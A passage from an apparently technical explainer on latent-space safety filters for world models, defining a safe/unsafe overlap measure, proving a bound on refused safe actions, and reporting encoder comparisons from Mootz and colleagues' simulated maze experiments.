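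If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe actions, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

They prove that if a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions, it must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. It can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing the whole cell, including the safe actions there. Suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe actions, and 0, 1 and 20 unsafe ones. The filter has to refuse the last two cells, which contain 40 of the 100 safe actions. Refusing only those two cells achieves the minimum.

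This bound does not apply to every filter, because a trained classifier can treat two situations in the same cell differently if their latent states differ. But if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state and action, no filter that uses only those inputs can separate them.

Mootz and colleagues tested three encoders on a simulated ball moving through a maze with a randomly placed block. They trained a classifier on each encoder's output and used held-out unsafe actions to set its threshold so that it would accept about 2% of them. This is also conformal prediction, but it is calibrated on unsafe data, so it limits false acceptances instead of false alarms. The last column of the table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, excluding runs where the block made the goal unreachable.

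| Encoder | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe because of the block: accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions as the others. All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, but the filter using the ordinary world model accepted 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. A limit on the overall rate can therefore hide a serious weakness against one kind of hazard. The limit also applies only to random actions like those in the recordings, not to actions a planner chooses.

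To find the cause, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The ordinary world model put both scenes of every pair in the same cell, and its filter never distinguished between them. The separate encoder's filter made the correct decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs. An engineer could test the iDBF's encoder in the same way.

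The overlap depends on the size of the cells. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of latent cells from 100 to 200, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. A fair comparison of encoders therefore needs the same number of cells for each. It also needs recorded unsafe actions, because with safe recordings alone the overlap is zero for every encoder. If the cells and safe recordings stay fixed, adding unsafe actions can raise the overlap but never lower it, so a small collection of them may make an encoder look better than it is.
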